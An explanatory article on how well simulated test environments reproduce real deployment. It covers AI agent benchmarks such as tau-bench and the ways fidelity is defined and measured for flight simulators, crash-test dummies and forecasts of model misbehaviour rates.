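# How faithfully simulated test environments reproduce real-world deployment

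## What a simulated test stands in for, and the terms used

A simulated test environment is an artificial setting in which evaluators observe an AI system, a robot or a vehicle before or instead of observing it in real use. Flight simulators and crash tests are familiar examples. Evaluators use newer ones to test AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools. The purpose is to learn about something outside the test, so a result is useful only to the extent that it also holds there.

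An online shop might want an AI agent to handle refunds. In real use, customers will write to the agent, and it will look up their orders, apply the shop's returns policy and either issue or refuse a refund. Before customers use the agent, the shop's engineers test it with a copy of the order database on a separate machine. A second language model follows a short brief to play a customer who bought two lamps, received one broken and wants a refund for both. When the conversation ends, a grading program compares the copied database with the state that correct handling would have produced, and records a pass or a fail.

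Only the agent is the same on both sides. Everything else in the test replaces something.

| In the test | In real use |
|---|---|
| Copied order database | Live records, which staff and other customers keep changing |
| Refund function that alters one row of the copy | Payment company that moves money, sometimes late or not at all |
| Language model with a brief | Customers with their own reasons, moods and ways of writing |
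| Grading program | Consequences for shop and customer: a correct payment, a complaint, a loss |

The agent is the *system under test*, and the real use the shop wants to learn about is *deployment*, which engineers also call *production* for AI models. The language model playing the customer is a *user simulator*. To judge the test itself, engineers need a *referent*, meaning the real system or trusted data about it, such as the shop's records of past refund conversations. In *Constructing a Metric for Fidelity in Model Validation*, a report for the US military's testers, Weeks, Jones and Key (2022) accept measurements, other models, equations from known physics and expert predictions as referents. Evaluators therefore usually compare a simulation with some record of reality, which can itself have gaps.

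The refund test is a small version of τ-bench, a public benchmark from the company Sierra that originally covered retail and airline customer service. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule. Researchers can replace one part of such a test and keep the rest. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) kept τ-bench's agent and grader but replaced the simulated customer with 451 real people across 165 tasks. This isolates the effect of the customer from the effects of the database and the grading.

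### Kinds of test setting

Evaluators call many different things a "sandbox". Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) object in *AI Sandboxes* that the shared name gives a reviewer little basis for judging the evidence. It is more informative to ask what responds to the system's actions.

A static question set does not respond to the agent's actions. For example, a shop might give the agent 200 written refund cases and ask for the right decision in each. The agent uses no tools, and an early mistake cannot lead to a later one.

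In a sandbox with real software, the agent uses working programs, such as a database server or a web shop. These usually run inside a container, an isolated environment on a computer that the evaluator can wipe and restore. The software behaves as it would in production, though the customers and orders may be invented.

Emulated tools replace the real software as well. A *tool simulator*, often a language model, reads the agent's request and makes up the reply that a bank or an email service would have sent. ToolEmu, an early tool simulator, used GPT-4 to imitate 311 tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluation took about 15 minutes with ToolEmu and about eight hours with real sandboxes. However, human reviewers judged that only 68.8 per cent of the failures ToolEmu flagged could happen in reality.

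Replay starts from a recording of real use. The shop could take last month's conversations, cut each one off just before the human clerk's reply, and let the agent write the next message. Everything up to the cut is real, but the recording doesn't show how the customer would have responded to the agent's message. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks and services, describes a similar practice in which the agent works through frozen logs and change histories from past breakdowns.

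For machines that move, a physics simulator calculates motion, contact and sensor signals from equations. MuJoCo does this for robots and CARLA for cars in city traffic. A physical mock-up substitutes one physical thing for another, such as a crash-test dummy for a passenger. Many test rigs combine the two. Singh and colleagues describe a warehouse robot whose real gripper handles a real load in a simulated warehouse, an arrangement engineers call hardware in the loop.

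These settings range roughly from cheap and artificial to expensive and close to deployment, and evaluators of AI agents mostly use those nearer the artificial end. Li, Fung and colleagues sorted 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found that 34 used sandboxes, which in their classification include invented tools. Four ran real tools in containers, one worked on live systems and one used a language model to emulate its tools. More realistic tests do not replace the artificial ones, however. Singh and colleagues point out that a field trial cannot recover a software timing fault that nobody logged, while a repeatable simulation cannot establish how fast a physical relay responds.

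### Why evaluators simulate

In a simulated test, a refund agent that misreads the policy pays out no real money, and a driving program that fails in the CARLA simulator hits nobody. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for simulation besides safety: real interaction costs money, its data may be private, and real settings do not repeat themselves. To compare two versions of an agent, an evaluator needs both to face the same customer on the same day with the same stock, which a real shop cannot arrange.

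*DynSTEER* (2026), a study of how to grade agents while they are still working, ran 509 tool-use scenarios on local software because live outside services go down, change their data formats, respond slowly and limit the number of requests. Local software also let the researchers inspect the complete state of the environment at each stage, which an outside company would be unlikely to allow.

A model that has not been released has no deployment to observe, and its developer wants the test result to decide whether to release it. Weapons testers have a similar problem with enemy equipment they do not possess. The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) permits testers to simulate threats and targets when the real ones are unavailable, and scenarios that are too large or dangerous to stage.

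### Fidelity, accuracy, realism, verification and validity

*Fidelity* is the degree to which a test setting reproduces its referent. Exactly what the setting has to reproduce is disputed, but several related terms are easier to define.

*Accuracy* concerns particular quantities. In the glossary of NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, it is the degree to which a variable in a simulation conforms to a true value, a standard or a referent. A simulation can be accurate on average and still misrepresent its referent, as Weeks and colleagues illustrate with the flight time of an imaginary missile. Suppose that real flights average 20 minutes with a spread of 3.3 minutes, while simulated flights also average 20 minutes but with a spread of 8.02. Their fidelity score multiplies a term for accuracy by a term for variability:

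f = exp[−(μₘ − μᵣ)² / (2σᵣ²)] × exp[−(σₘ − σᵣ)² / (σₘσᵣ)]

Here μ is the mean, σ is the spread (a standard deviation with an allowance for limited precision), and the subscripts m and r mark the model and the referent. Each term runs from 0 to 1. The means agree, so the accuracy term is 1, but the variability term is 0.43, which lowers the fidelity score to 0.43. A refund test could have the same fault if its conversations had the right average length but never included the rare dispute that lasts forty messages.

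In ordinary speech, *realism* is how lifelike a setting looks to a person. The NAFEMS glossary defines fidelity as "a measure of the realism of a model or simulation". But a simulation can look lifelike and still behave differently from what it represents. A simulated customer who makes typing errors and swears may look authentic yet accept a refusal far sooner than real customers do. Similarly, a realistic image of a robot gripper closing on a cup is no evidence about the force of the contact, which Singh and colleagues say must be measured separately.

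The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines *verification* as determining that a simulation matches its developer's description and specifications. It defines *validation* as determining how accurately the simulation represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use".

τ-bench supplies a clear failure of verification. For *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a version of the test on a Princeton University site, the curators kept 26 of the 50 original airline tasks and dropped the others for faults in grading or description. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the test's own policy forbade it to cancel. Nobody needs data from a real airline to see that this is wrong. Sierra has since worked a broad set of corrections into the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Such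 repairs leave validation still to do, because a simulated customer can follow its brief to the letter and behave like no customer the shop has ever had.

*Validity*, which validation checks for, means that a simulation is accurate enough for one stated use. The same refund test may be valid for finding out whether the agent enters the right order number but not for finding out how often it gives in to an angry customer. The Department of Defense requires a statement of intended use to name the class of problem, how people will apply the simulation and the kind of output they will take from it. According to its manual for operational testing, a simulation may be valid under some conditions but not others, and testers must not validate it with the data they used to build it. Weeks and colleagues complain that thorough validation is rare in practice, and that validation commonly ends in a single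 yes or no that nobody revisits when the use changes or new data arrive.

### Four elements in which a test and its referent can differ

If the refund agent handles 90 per cent of simulated conversations correctly and 80 per cent of real ones, the *sim-to-real gap* is ten percentage points. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the score in simulation minus the score on the same measure in the real world.

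A scheme borrowed from robotics, also used in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), helps locate the source of a gap. (RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward.) The scheme describes behaviour as a loop. The surroundings are in some state, the system receives an observation of that state and chooses an action, the surroundings pass into a new state, and a rule scores the result. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a set of benchmarks, applies the same scheme to software that controls traffic lights.

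| Element | Meaning | Refund agent | Traffic-light controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the system receives about its surroundings | Customer's messages, order records | Sensor readings of waiting cars |
| Action | What the system can do, and how its surroundings carry out a request | Tools for finding orders and paying refunds | Request for a green light, which may take effect after a delay |
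| Transition | How the surroundings respond | Customer's next message, success or failure of the payment | Movement of cars through the junction |
| Reward | How evaluators judge success | Comparison with the correct final database | Time that drivers spend waiting |

A state s produces an observation h(s), a requested action a is executed as g(a), and T(s′ | s, g(a)) is the probability that the next state is s′. A simulation has an observation gap if its h differs from deployment's, an action gap if its g differs, a transition gap if its T differs, and a reward gap if its scoring rule, R, differs.

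The reward gap needs separate treatment. If the scoring rule stays the same, an evaluator can subtract one score from the other to measure how much a difference in observation, action or transition lowers the score. If the rule changes, the two scores measure different things, so subtracting them means little. *Sim2Signal* handles that case by training a second controller directly on the deployment objective and measuring how far the first one falls short of it.

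Differences can also offset one another. An unusually patient simulated customer raises the refund agent's score, and a grader that rejects acceptable solutions lowers it. In a test with both faults, the agent's score might match its real-use success rate of 80 per cent only because the two errors cancel out.

### Four views of fidelity

There are four competing views of what makes such a test faithful. On the first, a test is faithful to the degree that it resembles the real system in its state and behaviour, an idea with a standard definition from 1999. On the second, it is faithful to the degree that its results predict the results of deployment, whatever its parts look like. On the third, it is faithful when the system under test cannot distinguish it from real use. On the fourth, examining the test cannot establish how the system will behave in deployment, and only measurement in real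 use can.

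## The first view: fidelity is resemblance to the real system

In 1999 a study group of the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization, which writes standards for linking simulators, published what became a standard definition of fidelity. According to Hughes and Rolek (2003), who quote the definition in *Fidelity and Validity*, Gross and the group's other members meant by fidelity how closely a simulation matches the "state and behavior" of a real object, feature, condition or chosen standard, or a person's perception of one. The group added that descriptions of a simulation's fidelity should generally name the measures, standards or perceptions they are based on.

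"State" here means how things stand at one moment, and "behaviour" means how they change and respond. In the online shop's refund test, the state includes the orders and the customer's balance. The behaviour includes how customers answer a refusal and how payments fail.

The argument for this view starts with a test that matches deployment in observation, action and transition in every state the agent can reach, and that begins from the same mix of situations. Because the agent is also the same, every sequence of events is exactly as likely in the test as in real use, so any score computed from those sequences must also agree. The shop could use such a copy to count overpaid refunds this year and, after a courier strike next year, to find out how the agent handles hundreds of late parcels, even though nobody had strikes in mind when building it. If a test has only been shown to predict overpaid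 refunds, the shop has no such assurance about strikes.

In practice, a copy matches the real system only approximately, and small errors accumulate over a long task. If 1 per cent of a simulated customer's replies differ from what a real customer would have written, about a third of conversations with 40 such replies will contain at least one difference (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). Many of these differences will be harmless, but anyone who trusts a copy because it matches "closely enough" needs a way to measure how close it is.

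### A score for resemblance

Weeks and colleagues' fidelity score multiplies a term for accuracy by a term for variability. They designed it for the STAT Center of Excellence, a group at a US Air Force base that advises military programmes on test statistics. They wanted a simulation that people could trust as a stand-in for reality.

Both terms use a measure of spread that combines two kinds of uncertainty:

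s* = √(s² + δ²/12)

Here s is the ordinary standard deviation over repeated runs, and δ is the width of the band within which engineers can place a single result. If the true value is equally likely to lie anywhere in that band, its variance is δ²/12. In their example of an imaginary missile, engineers trust a simulated flight time to within one minute either way, so δ is 2 minutes. Simulated flights with a standard deviation of 2 minutes therefore have a spread of √(4 + 4/12), or about 2.08 minutes.

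Weeks and colleagues work through four cases, with all times in minutes:

| Case | Real flights (mean, spread) | Simulated flights (mean, spread) | Accuracy term | Variability term | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and spread right | 20, 2.1 | 20, 2.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the mean wrong | 25, 2.1 | 30, 2.08 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Only the spread wrong | 20, 3.3 | 20, 8.02 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
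| Mean and spread wrong | 25, 3.3 | 30, 8.02 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

When only the mean is wrong, it is off by 5 minutes, or 2.38 times the real spread. The accuracy term is then exp(−2.38²/2), or 0.06. The spreads agree, so the variability term is 1 and the product stays at 0.06. When only the spread is wrong, the variability term is exp[−(8.02 − 3.3)²/(8.02 × 3.3)] = exp(−0.84), or 0.43.

Multiplying the terms prevents a good match on one from hiding a bad match on the other, because the product can never exceed the smaller term. An average would give 0.53 to the simulation whose flights run five minutes too long, only because its spread is right. Weeks and colleagues also rejected weights chosen by the user, because these would make the score subjective.

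Oddly, the simulation in the table that gets both the mean and the spread wrong scores 0.14, higher than the 0.06 for the one that gets only the mean wrong. Both miss the mean by five minutes, but the accuracy term divides that error by the spread of the real flights, so the same error counts for less when the spread is larger. This is a reasonable way to measure how surprising the error is, but it is less helpful to an engineer who needs flight times correct to within three minutes, because both simulations fail that requirement equally.

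The score is also less reliable when live data are scarce. The imaginary programme could afford only five live flights in each condition, against 100 simulated ones. In the case where simulation and reality agree almost perfectly, the five flights happened to show a spread of 3.20 instead of the true 2.1, and the score fell from 1.00 to 0.90. Weeks and colleagues then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes, from five to 50 live flights. The scores from small samples varied widely and were generally too low. Many military tests run each condition only once, which gives no standard deviation.

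Each score also covers one output under one set of inputs. Taylor, Louis and Mocko (2025) make this restriction a general rule in *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation*, where a model's fidelity has no value until someone states the conditions. Their example uses y = x as a model of y = sin(x). With x in radians, the model is within 1 per cent up to about 14 degrees, but at 90 degrees it is 57 per cent too high. An engineer who compared the two only at small angles would measure excellent fidelity and have no warning of the error at large ones.

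This weakens the promise about unforeseen tests, which depends on a match in every state the agent can reach. Engineers measure the match in states for which they have data. To infer that it holds in other states, they need some reason to believe that the simulation works the same way as the real system, and matching outputs are imperfect evidence of that. Taylor and colleagues describe two models that predict coin tosses, one right half the time and the other right 20 per cent of the time. The second looks worse but contains more information about the coin, because reversing its predictions makes them right 80 per cent of the time. They also compare a simple curve with a very flexible one, both fitted to the same noisy measurements. The flexible curve passes closer to the points, but it is not clearly a better representation of the process that produced them.

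### Flight simulators

Aviation regulators rely on resemblance when they let pilots train in a simulator instead of an aircraft. For many years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted simulator training only as a supplement to training in the aircraft. In 1980, according to its *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), the FAA began to accept simulators for some or all of the required training and testing, depending on the simulator's qualification level.

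To qualify a simulator, engineers compare it with flight-test data. They take a record of a manoeuvre in the real aircraft, repeat the manoeuvre in the simulator, and check that the two records stay within fixed tolerances. The FAA's *14 CFR Part 60* (2016), a consolidated text of the US rules, sets tolerances for everything from the force on a rudder pedal to the handling of an aircraft with a failed engine. A few of them are:

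| Manoeuvre | Permitted difference from the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Normal landing, from 200 feet above the ground until the nosewheel touches down | 3 knots of airspeed, 1.5° of pitch, 1.5° of angle of attack, and 10 feet or 10 per cent of height |
| Change of engine power during the approach | 3 knots of airspeed, 100 feet of altitude, and 1.5° or 20 per cent of pitch |
| Approach to a stall | 3 knots in the speed at which the stall warning comes, and 2° each of pitch, angle of attack and bank |
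| Flight beyond the stall angle | No numerical limit, but changes must follow the correct trend |

An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, becomes so large that the wing loses lift. Flight-test data can be scarce at these angles because collecting them puts the crew at risk. The FAA lets engineers fill the gap with data from an engineering simulator for angles beyond the point where the aircraft's stall protection activates. At those angles, one simulation can therefore be judged by how closely it resembles another simulation.

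The FAA requires the full stall test only for simulators in which pilots will practise full stalls. Its *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016) added and improved standards for training in unusual flight conditions and bad weather. The number of comparisons has therefore grown as airlines have wanted to teach more. Even in aviation, where engineers have more data about the real system than in most fields, a simulator qualifies by matching the aircraft in the manoeuvres regulators have chosen to check.

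Roza (2005), in *Simulation Fidelity Theory and Practice*, reviewed the main ways of assessing fidelity and found the American and European aviation standards the best defined. They combine a comparison of the simulator against flight data, a check that its instruments and controls work properly, and a qualified evaluator's judgement of how it behaves. Roza also notes their limits: they suit civil aircrew training, assume plentiful flight-test data, and produce a result only when the simulator is complete.

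The evaluator's judgement is needed because tolerances apply mainly to parts. The University of Liverpool's *Simulation Fidelity through an Adaptive Pilot Model* notes that a European standard sets criteria for the motion system, the visual system, the sound and the mathematical model of the aircraft, and also requires pilots to fly typical missions in the assembled simulator. The fidelity of the whole is harder to measure, and the Liverpool researchers argue that a part's fidelity bears on whether the simulator is fit for its purpose only if some measure links the part to the whole. Several groups have tried to link the two by having pilots fly the same task in a simulator and in a real aircraft, and comparing how well they perform and how much they move the controls.

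Researchers also use flight simulators to study pilots, which makes the pilot part of the system under test. *A Handbook of Flight Simulation Fidelity Requirements for Human Factors Research*, compiled for the FAA by Rehmann, Mitman and Reynolds (1995), describes a group of heavy simulator users who want as much realism as possible because they believe pilots behave more as they do in flight when a simulator seems more realistic to them. Rehmann and colleagues expect higher fidelity to make behaviour more representative in studies of complete missions, since pilots who notice departures from normal practice may stop acting normally. But they warn that in a study of one narrow task, extra fidelity can add unwanted variation to the behaviour the researcher wants to measure. They advise researchers to check any simulator result in operation before drawing definite conclusions.

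### Crash-test dummies

A crash-test dummy has to respond to an impact as a human body would, a property engineers call biofidelity. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) assesses it by comparing the dummy's responses with those of human cadavers put through the same impacts. *Development of a New Biofidelity Ranking System for Anthropomorphic Test Devices* (2002) distinguishes external biofidelity, how closely the dummy's push against the vehicle matches a cadaver's, from internal biofidelity, how closely the dummy reproduces the bodily responses that best predict injury.

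Rhule, Donnelly and colleagues set out the current procedure in *A Methodology for Generating Objective Targets for Quantitatively Assessing the Biofidelity* of dummies. Researchers first adjust the cadaver measurements to a standard body size. They then line the curves up in time, so that a peak that comes slightly earlier in one body does not blur the average, and calculate the mean curve and the standard deviation around it. The score for one measurement, such as the force on the chest during the impact, is

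√R = √(DCV / CCV)

DCV, the cumulative variance between the dummy's curve and the cadaver mean, is in effect the sum of the squared differences at each moment. CCV is the same sum for a curve one standard deviation from the mean. The result is therefore the dummy's distance from the average cadaver, in units of the ordinary variation between cadavers.

For example, suppose the mean force on the chest at three moments is 1,000, 2,000 and 1,000 newtons, with a standard deviation of 200 newtons each time, and a dummy registers 1,300, 2,400 and 900. The differences are 300, 400 and −100, and their squares add up to 260,000. The squared standard deviations add up to 120,000. The ratio of the first sum to the second is 2.17, and its square root is 1.47.

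NHTSA averages such scores over the tests on each body part and wants every part to score below 2.0. According to the *Biomechanical Response Requirements Manual* (Lee, Parent and colleagues, 2017), a dummy that scores below 2.0 responds as much like the cadavers as another human subject would. Scores up to 1 count as excellent, up to 2 as good, up to 3 as marginal, and above 3 as poor.

Rhule and colleagues found that the ratio can give very different dummies similar scores. They compared three dummies with a cadaver curve that had a sharp force peak. One dummy produced a peak of about the right size at the wrong moment and scored 1.44. The other two produced essentially no peak, yet scored 1.52 and 1.66. When the researchers shifted each curve to align best with the cadaver mean, the score of the dummy with the peak improved to 1.09, while the other scores barely changed, to 1.50 and 1.61.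 The revised system therefore scores shape and timing separately and combines the results. The shape scores of the two dummies without a peak would still fall in the "good" band.

The system has at least given engineers a consistent basis for choosing between designs. Parent, Craig and Moorhouse compared two frontal-impact dummies, the newer THOR and the older Hybrid III, in 21 test conditions. THOR scored better on internal biofidelity in five of seven body regions and on external biofidelity, which concerns how the dummy loads the vehicle, in six of seven. Overall, both dummies rated good on internal biofidelity, but Hybrid III rated only marginal on external biofidelity.

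The pass level depends on how much cadavers vary, so when they vary widely, a dummy can be far from the average and still pass. Similarly, the missile simulation was penalized less for a five-minute error when real flights varied more. A cadaver is also an imperfect stand-in for a living passenger, who may brace before the impact. Lee and colleagues warn that a satisfactory result in their tests, which cover impacts and mainly single parts of the body, does not guarantee acceptable biofidelity overall.

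NHTSA has been developing a small female version of the THOR dummy because belted women have a higher overall risk of injury and death than belted men in comparable crashes. Lee and colleagues had no original cadaver impact data for women of that size, so they derived the targets from those for a mid-sized man, assuming that human tissue has about the same density and stiffness in all adults. A small woman's head weighs 3.70 kilograms and the man's weighs 4.54, a ratio of 0.82. They therefore reduced the weight that strikes the dummy's forehead from 23.4 to 19.2 kilograms, and the expected forces fall by a similar factor. NHTSA later ran one prototype three times in each of 23 conditions and gave it an overall rank below 2.0, or "good". If the targets in those tests came from the same scaling, the strength of that rank as evidence that the dummy resembles small women depends on how well the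 assumption about tissue holds.

### Objections from failures and from training

In 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed, Boeing admitted that simulators of the aircraft did not correctly reproduce some flight conditions. A supporter of the first view can fairly reply that the simulators did not resemble the aircraft closely enough, and that correcting them was the proper remedy. But this reply doesn't help anyone decide beforehand whether to trust a simulator. A list of passed comparisons doesn't show how accurate the simulator is in conditions the list leaves out, and the promise about unforeseen tests would be most valuable in unexpected conditions.

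Reuse has exposed the same weakness in defence simulations. Roza describes a project that connected existing simulations of several warships to study how the ships would defend themselves together against an air attack. Each ship's radar model had been good enough for its original purpose, but some of the models ignored weather and other conditions that limit detection. In the combined exercise, some ships could therefore detect the target while others could not. Although the model of the data link between the ships was good, the radar reports they exchanged over it conflicted, and the situation became unlike anything the real fleet would face.

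Research on training raises a different objection, that closer physical likeness may bring little benefit. In a 1980 study summarised by Roza, a NATO advisory group reported that effective pilot training does not necessarily need a high-fidelity simulator, and that experience had sometimes shown the opposite. The group thought buyers asked for maximum realism partly because it made requirements simple to write and helped win over users. In medical education, Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012) and Hamstra and colleagues (2014) reported little link between a simulator's physical fidelity and how much trainees learned from it.

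These findings apply only indirectly to testing. A trainer wants the learner to perform better afterwards, and a simplified exercise can achieve that by removing distractions. An evaluator wants to know how the system will perform amid those distractions. If the shop left angry customers out of its refund test, a new clerk training with it might learn the returns policy faster, but the test would overstate how well the agent copes with the public. The training research shows that effort spent on physical likeness can be wasted, but not that an evaluator can do without other kinds of likeness.

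### Physical and functional fidelity

Supporters of the first view usually answer that a simulation has to resemble the real system in the features that matter. They often draw on a distinction that Robert Hays developed in the 1980s in work on US Army training. *Physical fidelity* is likeness in look and feel, while *functional fidelity* is likeness in the information people receive, the knowledge they need to operate the equipment, and how they can respond. In the refund test, using the shop's real logo and page layout would add physical fidelity, and including a payment service that sometimes takes three days or fails without notice would add functional fidelity. An agent that works through software commands will have to deal with the failed payment but may never see the logo.

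Hays also tried to quantify the distinction by scoring each task as a weighted sum of its physical and functional fidelity. Roza finds the result vague, because Hays did not define the quantities that make up each score or explain how to obtain the weights. Adding the scores also lets high fidelity of one kind compensate for low fidelity of the other, which Weeks and colleagues avoided by multiplying.

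At the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), human evaluators compare each element of a simulation with the real task and rate it on a six-point scale. The ratings cover what users see, hear and touch, how people interact, and how the system behaves in response. Bush, quoted in GTRI's *Evaluating fidelity of a simulation*, argues that people can rate a system's fidelity only in the context of the tasks it has to support.

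Hughes and Rolek write, "Fidelity can be measured, validity must be judged." They treat fidelity as an objective comparison with the referent and consider purpose only when judging whether the simulation suits a particular application. A crude representation of one part can be valid if that part doesn't affect the question under study, and a detailed one can be useless for that question. On Bush's account, by contrast, a simulator's fidelity can change when its users take up a new task, even if nobody alters the machine. Under Hughes and Rolek's definition, fidelity stays the same across tasks, but a tester can't tell from the measurement alone whether to trust a result.

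In practice, both accounts require someone to choose the features. Hughes and Rolek show this with the crew of a ground-based air-defence missile. They list the crew's jobs, such as tracking and launching, along one side of a grid and human abilities, such as perception and decision-making, along the other, then rate how critical each combination is. For a missile that the crew steers by radar, they rate tracking skill as highly critical, because enemy jamming often forces the crew to track the target by hand and any tracking error becomes an error in the missile's aim. A simulation that assumed perfect automatic tracking would therefore misrepresent the whole weapon, even if it reproduced the control panel exactly.

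One reason to choose which features to copy is cost. Hughes and Rolek describe a curve on which early spending improves fidelity a lot and later spending improves it very little, so a developer who tries to copy everything will spend most of the money on details with little effect. Being selective also accounts for the training studies, since improving irrelevant features should have no benefit.

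Selecting only the features that matter to a test, however, gives up the original attraction of resemblance, which was that it would support tests nobody had yet thought of. A developer cannot select the features that matter to an unknown test. The warship radars had the right features for their first use but lacked some that the second one needed. A narrower claim still holds, that a simulation faithful in certain respects supports any test that depends only on those respects. For example, if the shop has copied its returns policy and order records exactly, it can devise new tests of whether the agent applies the policy correctly to those records without validating the copy again each time.

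To use the narrower claim, a developer has to know which kinds of resemblance a test depends on. Hughes and Rolek give the example of a feature of crew performance that experts rank as important but that makes no difference across the conditions in a particular study. They would accept a cruder version of it and spend the money elsewhere. To find out whether a feature makes a difference, the developer has to vary it and see whether the results change, so the choice of what to copy depends on results as well as likeness.

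## The second view: fidelity is predicting real results

Supporters of the second view judge a simulator by whether its results match those of deployment, even if it looks crude. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers should judge simulators for indoor robot navigation mainly by whether a method that wins in simulation also wins on a real robot, and less by how realistic the images and physics are. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) similarly concludes from this line of work that developers should use paired measurements from simulation and reality to show that a simulator is useful, instead of assuming it is because its images look realistic.

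Suppose the online shop has two tests of its refund agent. In the crude one, customers send one of twelve stock messages and a single line of code stands in for the payment company. In the lifelike one, a language model plays customers with names, moods and spelling mistakes. The shop wants to know how often the agent refunds too much. For the most recent agent, the crude test gave 8 per cent and the lifelike test gave 3 per cent, while the rate in real use was 8 per cent. The two previous agents showed a similar pattern. If this rate is all the shop needs, it has good reason to prefer the crude test, which also costs less to run.

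Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, describes the purest form of this idea, called "positive economics", which requires only that a model's outcomes be correct, whatever its assumptions or internal structure. Sargent instead advises developers to compare outcomes and also check the program, the data and the theory behind the model.

Extra detail can even do harm. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) found that robots learned to navigate real buildings better in a simulator with a simple model of motion, fitted to real measurements, than in one with more elaborate physics. The elaborate simulator ran slowly, which limited practice, and the robots adapted to errors in its physics. This finding is about training, like those from the studies of trainee pilots and doctors, but the errors would also be present in a test, and a tester who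 assumed the detailed physics was accurate could miss them.

### Validity for an intended use

The second view requires a rule for how close a match has to be, and Sargent gives a procedure for setting one and judging whether a simulator is valid for a stated use. Before building the simulator or soon after starting, the developer names the outputs that will answer the user's question and sets an acceptable range of accuracy for each. The accuracy of each output has to fall within its range under all the conditions in which people will use the simulator. A failure under any of those conditions makes the simulator invalid for that use, but passing many tests doesn't guarantee that it is valid under all of them.

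The right range depends on the decision. Suppose the shop will release any agent that handles at least 90 per cent of conversations correctly. A simulator that gives 97 per cent when the real figure is 93 leads to the right decision. If it gives 91 when the real figure is 87, the error is still four points, but the shop releases an agent it should have held back. For such decisions, Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, propose directly measuring the probability that a robot's real success rate exceeds a threshold, given its success rate in simulation.

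*An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2015) advises developers to keep a model as simple as its purpose allows, because accuracy costs money. It adds that researchers have paid little attention to how to work out the minimum accuracy a purpose requires.

The check is unreliable when real data are scarce. A shop with 50 real conversations, 40 of them successful, knows its real success rate only to within about 11 percentage points, so it cannot tell whether a simulator's predicted rate is within three points of the real one. Sargent distinguishes the risk of rejecting a valid model, which falls on the builder, from the risk of accepting an invalid one, which falls on the user, and insists on keeping the user's risk small. With so few conversations, the shop can keep that risk small only by rejecting many good simulators.

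### Differences and ratios

The simplest measure of accuracy is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the two scores. Sargent notes that developers usually state the accuracy they need in this form. The gap also makes practical consequences easy to estimate. With the refund agent's gap of ten percentage points, a shop with 5,000 refund requests a month should expect 500 more failures a month than the test predicted. The sign of the gap matters because a test that overstates success is more dangerous than one that understates it. Yang and colleagues' measure for a single robot task squares the difference, which removes the sign.

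For rare events, a small difference between the predicted and real rates can be a large error. Suppose a simulation predicts that a chatbot will give dangerous advice in 2 of every 100,000 conversations, and the real number is 40. The difference is only 0.038 percentage points, compared with ten for the refund agent, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would expect 2,000 cases of dangerous advice daily and get 40,000.

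The ratio of the simulated rate to the real one shows this error clearly. Here it is 2/40, or 0.05, so the forecast was one-twentieth of the real rate. But a ratio depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. If an agent succeeds in 99 per cent of simulated cases and 98 per cent of real ones, the ratio of the success rates is 1.01, which suggests near-perfect accuracy. The failure rates are 1 and 2 per cent, so the agent fails twice as often as the simulation predicted. The difference between the simulated and real rates is one percentage point whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. An evaluator who reports a ratio should therefore calculate it for the outcome that causes harm.

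Percentage errors are also larger for overestimates than for underestimates that are off by the same factor. When the real rate is 40, a forecast of 2 is wrong by 95 per cent and a forecast of 800 by 1,900 per cent, though both are off by a factor of 20. An underestimate can never be wrong by more than 100 per cent. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy*, showed that the average percentage error, the accuracy measure businesses use most, therefore favours forecasting methods that predict too little. An evaluator who used it to choose between simulators of harmful behaviour would tend to pick one that understates the harm.

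Tofallis recommends the logarithm of the ratio instead, which treats overprediction and underprediction alike. It also fixes a problem with averaging ratios. If one forecast is half the real rate and another is double, the ratios 0.5 and 2 average 1.25, which wrongly suggests a tendency to predict too much. Their logarithms average zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1. Scientists who model the radiation belts, the zones of charged particles around the Earth, have had the same problem. A Los Alamos National Laboratory report, *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, recommends that they use the median of the log ratios to measure bias and a related symmetric measure for accuracy.

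### Symmetric multiplicative error and rare events

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use a symmetric ratio to score OpenAI's forecasts of how often its models misbehave. For two rates r₁ and r₂, the symmetric multiplicative error is

max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

A perfect forecast scores 1x. If the real rate is 40, forecasts of 2 and 800 both score 20x. The measure doesn't show whether a forecast was too high or too low, so an evaluator has to report that separately.

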